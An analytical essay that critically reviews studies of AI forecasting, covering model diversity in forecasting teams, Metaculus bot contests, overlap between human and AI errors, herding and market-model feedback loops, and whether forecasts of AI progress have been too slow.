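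In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested five newer models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. They gathered research on each question in advance, put it into a fixed prompt, and asked each model three times. They used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 as released, plus an open OpenAI model with extra training on forecasting questions.

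GPT-5, Gemini and Kimi gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and the specially trained model differed more from the rest. Aitchison and colleagues scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with no model supplying more than three. The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. On a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the best team without Grok scored 1.7 points lower, although Grok ranked only third when the models forecast alone. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because one could replace the other.

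The similarity scores compare forecasts, not errors, so they have the opposite defect to Spiro's measure. Two models that both give 3% to an IPO nobody has mentioned agree because both are right. The team results are better evidence because they depend on what happened. However, Aitchison and colleagues picked the best of 101 teams on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals. A gap of 1.7 points could shrink a lot on new questions. The study also doesn't show how much these models would overlap if each did its own research. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that evaluations report both how much evidence the models had in common and how different the models were, but few of the figures in this area come with both.

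Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, reached a similar conclusion with 15 AIs, which had no search tools, and 254 questions from Manifold. Douven used a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) to weight each AI based on 160 older questions, then tested the weighted combination on 94 questions that resolved after all 15 had finished training. The combination had a Brier score of 0.241, against 0.313 for a plain average. AIs tended to get larger weights when their errors were less like the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), while accuracy had almost no correlation with weight (−0.08).

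This support is weaker than it looks. With only 15 models, a rank correlation of 0.48 or more in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven attributes this to the regression exploiting each model's particular biases, but regressions also tend to produce negative weights when their inputs are near-duplicates. The forecasts also contained little information for any method to combine, since the plain average did worse than answering 50% on every question and the weighted version did only slightly better.

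Douven's most useful result may be about memorization. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of questions that resolved before its training ended, and for 44% of those that resolved later. Models that have memorized the same outcomes will agree with each other and be correct, but memorization can't produce this agreement on questions that haven't resolved yet. Studies that test new models on old questions, including Spiro's, mix agreement from memorization with agreement between actual forecasts.

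### Two hundred and seventy-four bots

Metaculus provides a larger test, on questions whose answers nobody knew at the time. According to Wilson's report on the Summer 2026 round, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. When the Pros gave an outcome 70%, the larger team typically gave it about 62%. In the spring round, for which Metaculus counted 173 bots and 297 scored questions, accuracy peaked with teams of around ten bots and declined as teams grew.

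Weak forecasters usually wouldn't make a team's average forecast worse if their errors were unrelated. If ten bots had independent and equally large errors, adding 264 worse bots would still improve the average, as long as the new bots' errors were also independent and no more than about five times as large. If the ten good bots were typically 10 points off, the others would have to be typically more than 53 points off to make the average worse. So the weaker bots' errors must have been in the same direction often enough that averaging didn't cancel them out.

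The bots could err in the same direction without sharing a source. A probability can't exceed 100%, so bots that misjudge an event with a true chance of 97% will nearly all be too low. Cautious bots that pull their forecasts towards 50% add to the effect. Many hobbyists presumably also build on the same few commercial models and search services, in which case the 274 bots amount to far fewer than 274 independent attempts to answer the question. The score alone doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed. If Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results in the same round, part of their advantage is also luck.

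### Overlap between models and people

Whether an AI makes the same mistakes as a person matters most when the person doesn't know how good the AI is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) work out when a person can safely use an AI's forecasts. If she knows exactly how the forecasts relate to the truth, she can gain from any AI that isn't redundant with her own judgment. If she knows only the minimum strength of that relationship, she can still be sure of gaining when the AI's errors are unrelated to hers or tend to run in the opposite direction.

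Positive overlap is harder to deal with. She can then be sure of gaining only if

shared error < guaranteed link to the truth × noise share

The shared error is the covariance between a human forecaster's errors and the AI's. The guaranteed link is the smallest covariance that the AI's forecasts could have with the truth. The noise share is the fraction of the variation in the human's own signal that is noise. The shared error must be less than the noise share multiplied by the guaranteed link. For example, it must be less than half of the guaranteed link if half of the variation is noise, and less than a tenth for an expert whose noise share is only a tenth. The best human forecasters can therefore tolerate the least overlap between their errors and the AI's.

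Byun and Wilder then looked for overlap in two sets of forecasts. On 181 ForecastBench questions, GPT-5's errors had a correlation of 0.963 with those of expert human forecasters. This figure deserves very little weight, though if it were right, a person would have almost nothing to learn from the model. The same table lists a mean squared error of 0.514 for the humans, about twice the error from answering 50% every time. Bastani and colleagues reported a Brier score, which is also a mean squared error, of 0.081 for the benchmark's superforecasters.

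In another row of the table, GPT-5's error fell from 0.451 to 0.216 when Byun and Wilder told it to be unreasonable and go in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. Deliberately bad forecasts shouldn't have half the error of sincere ones, so the simplest explanation is that many outcomes were coded the wrong way round or matched to the wrong forecasts. That mistake would put the same false outcome into both the human and AI errors and push the correlation between them towards 1.

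The second set, which looks sounder, covers 43 survey experiments in the social sciences. People and GPT-5-mini forecast the size of each effect, and the correlation between their errors was 0.216. Both errors are measured against the experiment's actual result, which includes sampling noise that nobody could have predicted, so the true overlap in judgment may be even smaller. Byun and Wilder also cite Hewitt and colleagues, who collected the human forecasts and found that human and model forecasts each contained information about the effects that the other lacked. But GPT-5-mini's mean squared error was nearly three times that of the people, and a model's errors can easily differ from people's just because the model is weak.

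The overlap between human and AI errors may also vary by topic. Byun and Wilder combined human and AI forecasts using weights learned from all topics but one, then tested the combination on the topic left out. For studies of attitudes to immigration, the error was six times as large as with weights learned from other immigration studies. Such results are noisy, because the data cover 43 experiments spread over ten topics, but they give no support for assuming that a correlation measured in surveys also holds in other areas, such as elections.

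Douven's data also show that people had information the models didn't. In September 2024, when training ended for three of the GPT-5 models, Manifold's prices had a Brier score of 0.204 on the 208 questions in the main set. The three models did worse, scoring 0.328 to 0.347. The traders had no later news than the models at that date, so more recent news doesn't explain the gap. The models may still have known something the traders missed, as Bridgewater's system did.

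### Why better models agree more with people

Peng and colleagues report that Jeddi, Segovia-Martin and Servan-Schreiber (2026) found that more accurate language models make forecasts that correlate more closely with the human crowd's. They call this the accuracy–correlation effect. Whether it makes AI less useful as a second opinion as it improves depends on why the forecasts agree.

AI models and people could agree because both are close to the truth. Suppose the best available estimates vary across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the crowd is typically 10 points off. A model that is typically 30 points off, with errors unrelated to the crowd's, will have a correlation of 0.67 with the crowd's forecasts. If its typical error falls to 10 points, the correlation rises to 0.90. Their errors are still unrelated, so averaging the two forecasts would cut the typical error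 from 10 points to about 7. Models' correlation with the crowd should therefore rise as they become more accurate, even if they never share a source with people.

Agreement would be less useful if it came from shared sources. Suppose the best estimate of a candidate's chances is 40%, but one badly designed poll gets most of the coverage and the crowd forecasts 60%. A model will also forecast 60% if it reads the same coverage, or if it ignores the poll and copies the crowd's forecast.

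The last two cases need different remedies. If the poll misled both, giving the model other evidence would help, but a model that looked up the crowd's forecast needs to make its own forecast first. To tell these cases apart, researchers need human forecasts that the model could not have found. If the model still makes the crowd's mistakes, the cause must be shared evidence or shared habits of thought, and if it stops making them, it had been copying the crowd. Metaculus already hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, so its contests produce suitable data, though researchers would have to compare the Pros' and bots' errors on each question instead of their overall scores.

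Dominus has compared hundreds of ForecastBench entries with the market, so Good Judgment goes too far in saying that it is "entirely unexplored" whether the top-ranked systems forecast independently or just aggregate market prices. The comparison found a resemblance but could not show where it came from. The leading systems probably resemble the market partly because they are more accurate than their predecessors, partly because they read the same news as people, and partly because many of them can look up the odds. Only the gain in accuracy makes it reasonable to become more confident when the model and the crowd agree.

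## Has AI influence shown up in real forecasting crowds?

In studies where people saw an AI forecast, they typically moved their own forecasts about halfway towards it. Forecasting sites record people's forecasts but not what they read beforehand, so the same measurement isn't possible there. Spiro looked for indirect signs by checking whether crowd forecasts on Metaculus moved towards language models' views after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. He found no clear influence, but his data end only weeks after the launch.

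### Crowd forecasts before and after ChatGPT

Spiro found 179 yes-or-no questions that opened before June 2022 and resolved after June 2023. For each question, he took the last crowd forecast before 1 November 2022 and the first one after 1 February 2023. He then checked whether the crowd had moved toward the models' forecasts, which he collected in 2025.

It did, slightly (a correlation of 0.20). But the crowd and the models could both have been approaching the truth, so Spiro ran a regression that included the outcome:

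crowd's move = b₀ + b₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + b₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast) + error

b₁ measures how far the crowd moved towards what eventually happened, and b₂ measures how much further it moved towards the models. In effect, b₂ is the whole crowd's weight of advice. Spiro estimated b₁ at 0.061 and b₂ at 0.023, with a 95% interval for b₂ of −0.027 to 0.073. If the models were 30 points above the crowd on a question, the b₂ estimate implies that the crowd rose 0.7 points towards them, with an interval from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 2.2.

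Spiro concludes that movement towards the truth "fully explained" the correlation, but the study was too small to support that claim. If the true pull was 0.023, the study had about a 23% chance of detecting it. If a tenth of Metaculus forecasters had consulted a model that winter and moved 40% of the way to its answer, the crowd forecast would have moved roughly 4% of the way, and the study would have had only an even chance of detecting the shift. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect a pull of 0.023 reliably, but his standard error implies about 1,300, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions.

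Two flaws in the design could also make it show a pull where none existed. The models' training data ran well past February 2023, so a crowd reacting to that winter's news would seem to be following models that were later trained on it. The earlier crowd forecast also appears on both sides of the equation. If it was too high by chance in October, it would tend to fall by itself, and the models' forecast would tend to be below it, so the crowd would seem to move towards the models. Since both flaws push b₂ upwards and it still came out near zero, a large influence in those months is unlikely. But Spiro used models much newer than the original ChatGPT, so the study could miss a pull towards ChatGPT's answers where they differed from the newer models' answers.

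Spiro also found no fall in the variance of the crowd forecasts (p = 0.94). That test measures how the crowd's forecasts vary across questions, but herding narrows the spread of individual forecasts within a question. A thousand people whose forecasts ran from 20% to 60% could all move to 40% without changing their median, and the test would not detect it.

The bigger limitation is that the second crowd forecast could come from as little as nine weeks after ChatGPT's launch, before GPT-4 existed and when ChatGPT couldn't search the web. Metaculus also keeps each person's latest forecast in its crowd forecast, with less weight as it ages, so some of the forecasts in the second crowd forecast probably predated ChatGPT. Forecasters who ignored ChatGPT in January 2023 were probably right to, but by summer 2026 the ten best bots were about level with the Pros, and forecasters had good reason to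 consult one. Even a precise estimate of zero AI influence in early 2023 would therefore be weak evidence about its influence today.

### Bias by topic

In a third study, Spiro tested whether people had begun to make the models' characteristic mistakes. For example, if models overestimate the chance of technological breakthroughs more than the chance of wars, and people start to do the same after ChatGPT's release, the models may have influenced them. Spiro averaged the errors by topic, where a positive average means that forecasts were too high.

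| Topic | Questions before / after ChatGPT | Models' bias (points) | Crowd's bias before | Crowd's bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

Before ChatGPT, the crowd's biases correlated with the models' at 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what AI influence would produce. Spiro suggests that models learned people's existing biases from their training data, and that Metaculus users may later have noticed the models' overconfidence about technology and corrected for it.

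Five data points are too few to support either idea. The 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.99 for the first correlation and from −0.93 to 0.80 for the second, so the two could easily be equal. Most of the change comes from the technology category. Without it, the correlations are 0.55 before ChatGPT and 0.41 after. The later technology figure is based on only eight questions, so a different outcome on one of them would have moved the crowd's bias by 12.5 percentage points. Spiro's own test of the change gave p = 0.92, and he calls the study suggestive.

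The high early correlation could also arise because the models and the earlier crowd were scored on many of the same outcomes, while the later crowd was not. The table has a single figure for the models' bias on each topic, apparently pooled from both periods, and about three quarters of the questions come from before ChatGPT. If few of the technology events happened in those years, by chance or otherwise, the models and the earlier crowd would both look too optimistic about technology.

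### AI entrants and AI traders

AI systems now compete directly with people in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions. A bot from Preseen came third in spring 2026. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points and the best human was second with 621. AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville, who works with Preseen. De Neufville describes such results as more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

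With only fifty questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that the Preseen bot that came third in spring was about 40th partway through the summer, and that only two of the humans in spring's top ten were in the top ten again. A bot in the Cup may also be able to read the crowd's forecast, unlike the bots in Metaculus's contests against the Pros. A high rank therefore shows that a bot's forecasts are good, but the bot may have made them partly by using the forecasts of the people it beat.

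AI systems can change a prediction market's forecast by trading. A trader who buys a contract takes the cheapest offers first, so each purchase tends to move the price closer to the trader's forecast. The same post repeats a founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The claim is unaudited, the founder has a product to sell, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it at conferences. If the claim is roughly true, though, it is more direct evidence of AI influence than anything in Spiro's data. The founder said he couldn't repeat the result, partly because his AI had already taken the easy profits and partly because rivals with similar AIs were competing for the rest. His story doesn't show what share of Kalshi's trading comes from AI systems.

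Influence through human forecasters is harder to see, and de Neufville gives no figure for how many of them use AI. Metaculus does survey bot builders, and after its spring 2026 contest it reported that the ten best-placed respondents outside its own staff all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts. Nine of them used GPT-5.4. Metaculus also helps entrants get free credits for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and free access to the news service AskNews, according to its announcement of the summer contest. The leading bots therefore have much less separate information than a leaderboard of ten names suggests.

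### What Metaculus allows and hides

Metaculus's general competition rules, last changed in June 2025, let people use AI tools as long as the forecasts they submit reflect "their own decisions and understanding". The rules don't require people to disclose that they used AI. Bots can win prizes only in competitions that allow it. Market Pulse, a financial tournament that a Preseen bot recently won, allows it, but the Cup doesn't.

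Metaculus lets people consult a model before every forecast without telling anyone, but its rules for dedicated bot contests are stricter. They forbid any "human in the loop", so a developer may not adjust a bot's forecasts by hand, and they require bots to post a comment explaining each forecast.

Metaculus also tries to limit herding by hiding the crowd forecast, which a market can't do. According to its FAQ, nobody can see the crowd forecast for a while after a question opens, because the first few forecasts might bias later ones. Users can choose to keep it hidden after that. In a 2024 bot contest, Metaculus hid it for the whole 24 hours each question was open.

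By default, Metaculus excludes accounts registered as bots from its crowd forecast. But if fifty people ask the same chatbot and enter its answer themselves, all fifty forecasts count. Hiding the crowd forecast doesn't prevent this and might make it worse, because a forecaster who can't see what other people think may ask a model instead.

### The loop between markets and models

Some AI systems rely heavily on market prices, people shift their own forecasts towards AI forecasts, and people's trades set the prices. Researchers have evidence for each of these links but have not yet traced a forecast through all three. If AI forecasts do affect the prices that AI systems then rely on, the same evidence can be counted many times.

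Suppose a market prices an event at 40%. An AI's own analysis gives 60%, but its developers have told it to put 80% of the weight on the market price, so it publishes 44%. If the weights are right, 44% is the best available forecast, and both the price and the AI's forecast should settle there. Instead, traders read the AI's forecast and move the price halfway to it, to 42%. The next day the AI reads the new price, mixes in its own 60% again and publishes 45.6%. Traders again move the price halfway, to 43.8%.

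By the tenth day the price is about 53% and still rising slowly towards 60%, although nobody has learned anything new since the first day. The AI's analysis was supposed to get a fifth of the weight but eventually gets nearly all of it. In general, if the AI gives the market price a weight of *a* and traders move the price a fraction *w* of the way to the AI's forecast, each round closes *w*(1 − *a*) of the gap between the price and the AI's own view.

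An AI that only copies the market (*a* = 1) doesn't move the price, but it can slow the correction of mistakes. Suppose a careless buyer pushes the price from 40% to 50%, and other traders normally remove half of the remaining error each day. After three days, 1.25 points of the error remain. If some traders check with an AI that repeats the price back to them, and this halves the daily correction, 4.2 points remain. The error could even grow if a trader takes the AI's 50% as independent support for the price and buys more when she should sell.

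### When traders would break the loop

Anyone who knows that a market price is wrong can profit from correcting it. When the market puts an event at 53%, a contract that pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen costs 47 cents. If the right forecast is 44%, the contract is worth 56 cents, so buying it has an expected profit of 9 cents, or 19%. On a busy market that settles next month, somebody will probably buy it. AI traders may be among the first, because they can check hundreds of markets a week and find evidence that people miss. Trading on that evidence makes the price more accurate. De Neufville reports that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Metaculus question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

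The incentive weakens if the money is tied up for long. If the same contract settles at the end of 2035, a 19% return is about 2% a year, and a trader could do better with a savings account unless the exchange pays interest on the stake. The incentive is also weaker in small markets, where correcting the price might earn less than the research costs. Metaculus has no price to trade against, and a forecaster who answers 44% when everyone else says 53% improves her expected Brier score by only 0.008. The Metaculus Cup for autumn 2026, which runs until 1 January, has a prize pool of $5,000 for the whole season.

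Traders also have to know that the price is wrong. If most of them rely on AI systems that use the same models and news services, they may all agree with a mistaken price, however much money is at stake. The competition that the Kalshi founder described is less reassuring if his rivals are winning the same bets because they run similar models than if they are correcting each other's errors.

Some traders also profit by going along with the loop. A trader who expects the AI to publish 45.6% tomorrow can buy at 42% today and then sell to the people who follow the AI, whether or not the event happens. This works best on long-range questions, where no one will lose money on the outcome for years. The loop is therefore most dangerous for distant events in thin markets, where people also have the least chance to learn whether the AI is accurate, and least dangerous for questions that resolve soon,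 such as next month's interest rate.

### Should AI probabilities be prominent?

One argument for publishing AI forecasts is that they are cheaper than human ones. A team of human superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, so only a few institutions hire one, and only for a few questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that a well-known AI could do for anyone what a famous forecaster does for his readers. People could cite its numbers without explaining what a superforecaster is, and might be less likely to suspect it of political bias than a person. Other people can also score a published forecast later, which they can't do with a private chat.

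The worry is that everybody would move their forecasts toward a well-known AI forecast. As in the earlier example of a hundred people, the crowd would then take on the AI's errors, however many people were in it. Spiro adds that a model that shares people's biases may confirm those biases, whereas a colleague who disagreed might have made people reconsider. Competing brands would be of limited help if they run on the same GPT models.

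People don't always defer to prominent AI forecasts, though. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two AI systems about a verified treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, a cause its author's movement supports. The systems gave it probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. The author admits that he rejected the answers the first time they seriously challenged his views. He also doubts that AI forecasts will change public debate much, since people already repeat claims that any chatbot could correct. People may accept an AI's forecasts on questions they don't care about and ignore them on questions they do. That would protect the diversity of opinion on controversial questions, though for a poor reason.

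The treaty also shows how a forecast can affect its own accuracy. If donors saw 1%, believed it and stopped funding the campaign, the chance of a treaty might fall further, and the forecast would look better than it was. Traders couldn't profit by correcting it, because by then the low number would be right. Harford also worries that forecasts are often attempts to shape the future, and that very powerful companies control the systems now making them. He thinks people lose something, too, when they only read the answer. Taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised, according to research by the psychologists Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, but reading a probability on a website is unlikely to do the same.

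Displaying an AI probability prominently is riskier where many people already forecast well from separate evidence, because it can make their judgments less independent. Where there is no crowd forecast, that risk is absent, and even a mediocre AI probability may be better than a guess.

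## Do AI-assisted forecasts of AI progress become circular or overconfident?

Forecasts of AI progress can become circular in three ways. A model may repeat dates it learned from human writing, and people may take the repetition as confirmation. Forecasters may extrapolate from measures of AI progress that rely on ratings by AI systems. A published forecast may also affect how fast AI advances by changing investment or policy.

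All three loops are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured any of them from start to finish. Past forecasts show much more clearly that both people and AI forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. If they start to follow each other, they could therefore entrench underestimates of progress as easily as overestimates.

### A record of slow forecasts

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did much better than expected on tests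 of competition mathematics (MATH), academic knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and that superforecasters were further off than the experts. ChatGPT launched the month after the tournament ended, so AI advice can hardly have caused these errors.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Institute surveys regularly. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

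| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
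| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical panellist was further off. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only AI company leaders were generally too optimistic, and not by much. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

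The revenue figures agree with an independent count. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in late August. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than tripled in the next three months. For the two companies to have reached a combined $100 billion by July, Anthropic's revenue must have roughly doubled again, to about $60 billion, which fits Todd's figure of $65 billion for September. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion by then. Its creators estimate that overall progress has run at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

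Forecasters underestimated the speed of some developments, but most expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which Todd counts as correct. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 both gave it only a 5% chance that year. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that on 8 September OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids can "blow up". A 5%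 forecast gets a Brier score of 0.9025 when the event happens, close to the worst possible score of 1.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. By September it had settled five of the 11 predictions it follows, and four of them had been too early. One was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", and predictions of slow progress rarely make headlines. Another miss was Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. By August 2026, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its own systems. This covers only one company and is a weaker claim than Amodei's, but it fits Todd's observation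 that such leaders' predictions tend to come true late.

Forecasters have even underestimated progress in AI forecasting. In a February 2026 LEAP survey described by Good Judgment, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human baseline on ForecastBench by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. The best AI systems were still slightly behind in October 2026, but all three dates now look late. People who extended the trend line did better. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they had long expected AI to pass the baseline in 2026 or 2027.

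### Do the misses show bad method?

Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain. They have a good case, starting with the 5% forecast. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 5% still happen one time in twenty, and people naturally remember the times they do. The forecast was also reasonable given the history. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the seven Millennium problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one in the 26 years since, or about 4% a year.

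A long list of misses can also come from a single mistake. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older, slower one, so he often forecast something in between. Suppose the slow trend leads to a test score of 20% by a certain date and the fast trend to 60%. A forecaster who thinks the two equally likely minimises her expected squared error by answering 40%. If the fast trend continues, she will be 20 points too low, and she will be too low on every other test for the same reason, so ten such misses are little more informative than one.

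This defence works less well over several years. A forecaster who learns that progress has followed the fast trend should raise her next forecasts, and should then be about as likely to guess too high as too low. But forecasters underestimated progress in 2022, in 2025 and again in summer 2026. If high and low misses were equally likely, three misses would all fall in the same direction a quarter of the time, and all be underestimates an eighth of the time. Three underestimates could easily be chance, but Alexander says that the best forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

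Some of the mistakes also came from Todd's method. He had not fully appreciated that when scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who has seen a two-point gain and expects another will forecast a rise from 10% to 12%, when the trend points to 20%. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected this and gave the faster trend more weight, so at least part of the error was avoidable.

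The way tournaments select forecasters may add to the problem. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, suggests that people who do well on short-term questions learn to expect little change. In its example, a pandemic has a 2% chance of happening each year. Someone who always forecasts 0% will have a better record than someone who forecasts 2% until a pandemic comes, which takes 50 years on average. A tournament that ranked them after five years would have a 90% chance of putting the person who ignored the risk first. Superforecasters answer far more varied questions than this, but most political and economic questions reward a forecast of no change, though AI has recently been an exception.

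The essay also warns against treating superforecasters as a single group. Its author's group expected faster change from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. If the organisers had recruited other forecasters with equally good records, the published forecast might have been different.

### Models that repeat human timelines

An analyst who has read surveys that put some AI milestone around 2040 may become more confident when a model also predicts 2040. If the model learned the date from the same surveys, she is counting the same evidence twice.

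The shared 5% forecast on the Millennium problems could reflect herding, but people and AI systems could also have reached it separately by starting from the historical rate of about 4% a year. Alexander doesn't name the people or AI systems involved, or say whether they had seen each other's forecasts. Their agreement is therefore not good evidence that either group copied the other, though it does show that asking both would not have warned anyone.

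Better evidence would require people and models to answer the same questions about AI progress while researchers tracked which forecasts each had seen. LEAP includes suitable questions, but its published comparisons are between groups of people. The Metaculus contests that Wilson analyses include both people and bots, but they cover general events. No published experiment appears to have measured how people's forecasts of AI progress change after they see an AI's, or how a model's forecasts change after it is shown people's. Circularity in this area is therefore an inference from how models learn and how people respond to advice, rather than a measured effect.

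The direction of any such effect is also uncertain. Training text includes years of old predictions, many of which expected progress later than it came, and a model that repeated them would make the same error. But the three models in Spiro's study overestimated the chance of technological events, although on only two dozen questions, so a company that consults a model about AI can't safely correct its answer by moving every date earlier.

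The outcome of a forecast may be decades away, so a popular way to get feedback sooner is to ask forecasters what another group will predict a year from now. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* describes this method, which could become circular if forecasters consult AI models. Suppose the first group publishes a date of 2035, AI models pick it up, and members of the second group consult those models before answering. The first group would then score well partly because it had influenced the second group's answer, whether or not 2035 was right. The essay predates most of today's AI forecasters, and its only objection to the method is that chained forecasts add indirection and work.

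### A narrower spread with no new evidence

People often take agreement among experts as a sign of how much the experts know. Herding can produce such agreement simply by moving their estimates towards the same number. Suppose 25 experts each name the year in which they expect an AI milestone, and their answers average 2040 with a standard deviation of four years. If they all then see one AI forecast of 2036 and move halfway towards it, the standard deviation falls to two years.

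| | Before seeing the AI's date | After moving halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Average date | 2040 | 2038 |
| Standard deviation | 4 years | 2 years |
| Range covering about 95% of experts | 2032 to 2048 | 2034 to 2042 |
| Standard error of the average, if the dates were independent | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |

The spread halves however accurate the AI's date is, and would have halved even if the AI had picked 2036 at random or had picked 2060. A minister who sees only the second column might conclude that the experts had almost ruled out the years after 2042, although their only new information about those years is one AI's forecast.

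The standard error is the most misleading number in the table. It makes the average look accurate to within a few months, but it doesn't include the half of the AI's error that the experts now share. If the AI is typically wrong by six years, this shared error alone typically shifts the average by three years.

The experts who expected the fastest progress move their dates later, even though the AI's date is earlier than the average. Someone who had forecast 2030, for example, now says 2033. If the milestone arrives in 2030, the panel will have led her to abandon a correct forecast. Herding could therefore entrench slow forecasts without making the average later. In Todd's comparison, the most accurate forecasters were usually at the fast end of the range, which is where readers of the panel's results would most need to see disagreement.

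The amount of false confidence depends on what the panel publishes. A careful survey asks each expert for a range as well as a single date. Suppose each expert's own uncertainty has a standard deviation of ten years, and the standard deviation between experts falls from four years to two after they see the AI's date. Pooling their full distributions gives √(10² + 4²), or 10.8 years, before they see it and √(10² + 2²), or 10.2 years, afterwards, so herding barely narrows the stated uncertainty. It has a larger effect if people also become surer of their own answers, as the Zurich students did after seeing other people's guesses. If each expert's own standard deviation fell from ten years to seven, the pooled figure would be 7.3 years.

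Some of that extra confidence could be justified if the AI had a good record on such questions, but the record on AI progress gives little reason to narrow forecasts much.

### AI ratings in the measures of progress

Forecasters need measures of how fast AI is improving, and AI systems now help produce a few of them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude was in effect judging how much of the work it had led.

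Such a rating can be wrong even if the model isn't biased in its own favor. Suppose an engineer spends a morning thinking of an experiment, then gives Claude a two-line instruction to run it. The session record contains those two lines and hundreds of steps by Claude, so a rater who sees only the record could easily conclude that Claude led the work.

The low February figure reduces this worry. If the same model rated both months by the same standard and labelled under 1% of February's work AI-led, then it wrongly gave that label to at most 1% of the work. The same error rate in August would account for less than one of the 26 points. Rating error could explain much of the rise only if something changed between the two months, for example if a newer model applied the label more readily, or if much more of the work became borderline, like the engineer's experiment. Running the August rater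 on February's records would test for the first change, and having people label a sample from both months would test for the second.

An error in the rating matters more once forecasters extrapolate from it. The share of work rated AI-led rose from 1% in February to 26% in August. If the odds of a piece of work being AI-led kept growing at that rate, the share would reach about 92% by the following February. If the true share in August was only 13%, the same method gives 69%. Two data points are too few for a reliable forecast, but the example shows how a generous rater could make progress look much closer to full automation. An AI forecaster that used the published 26% would repeat the error, and its forecast would wrongly appear independent.

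Researchers can check some of a model's ratings without using another model. In a separate analysis of its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic had a model sort work sessions by purpose, then compared the labels with automatic records of what happened. Over 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code did show changes to code. This suggests that the model's labels are reliable for simple facts, but the records don't show whether the engineer or Claude had the important idea, which is the judgment behind the 26%.

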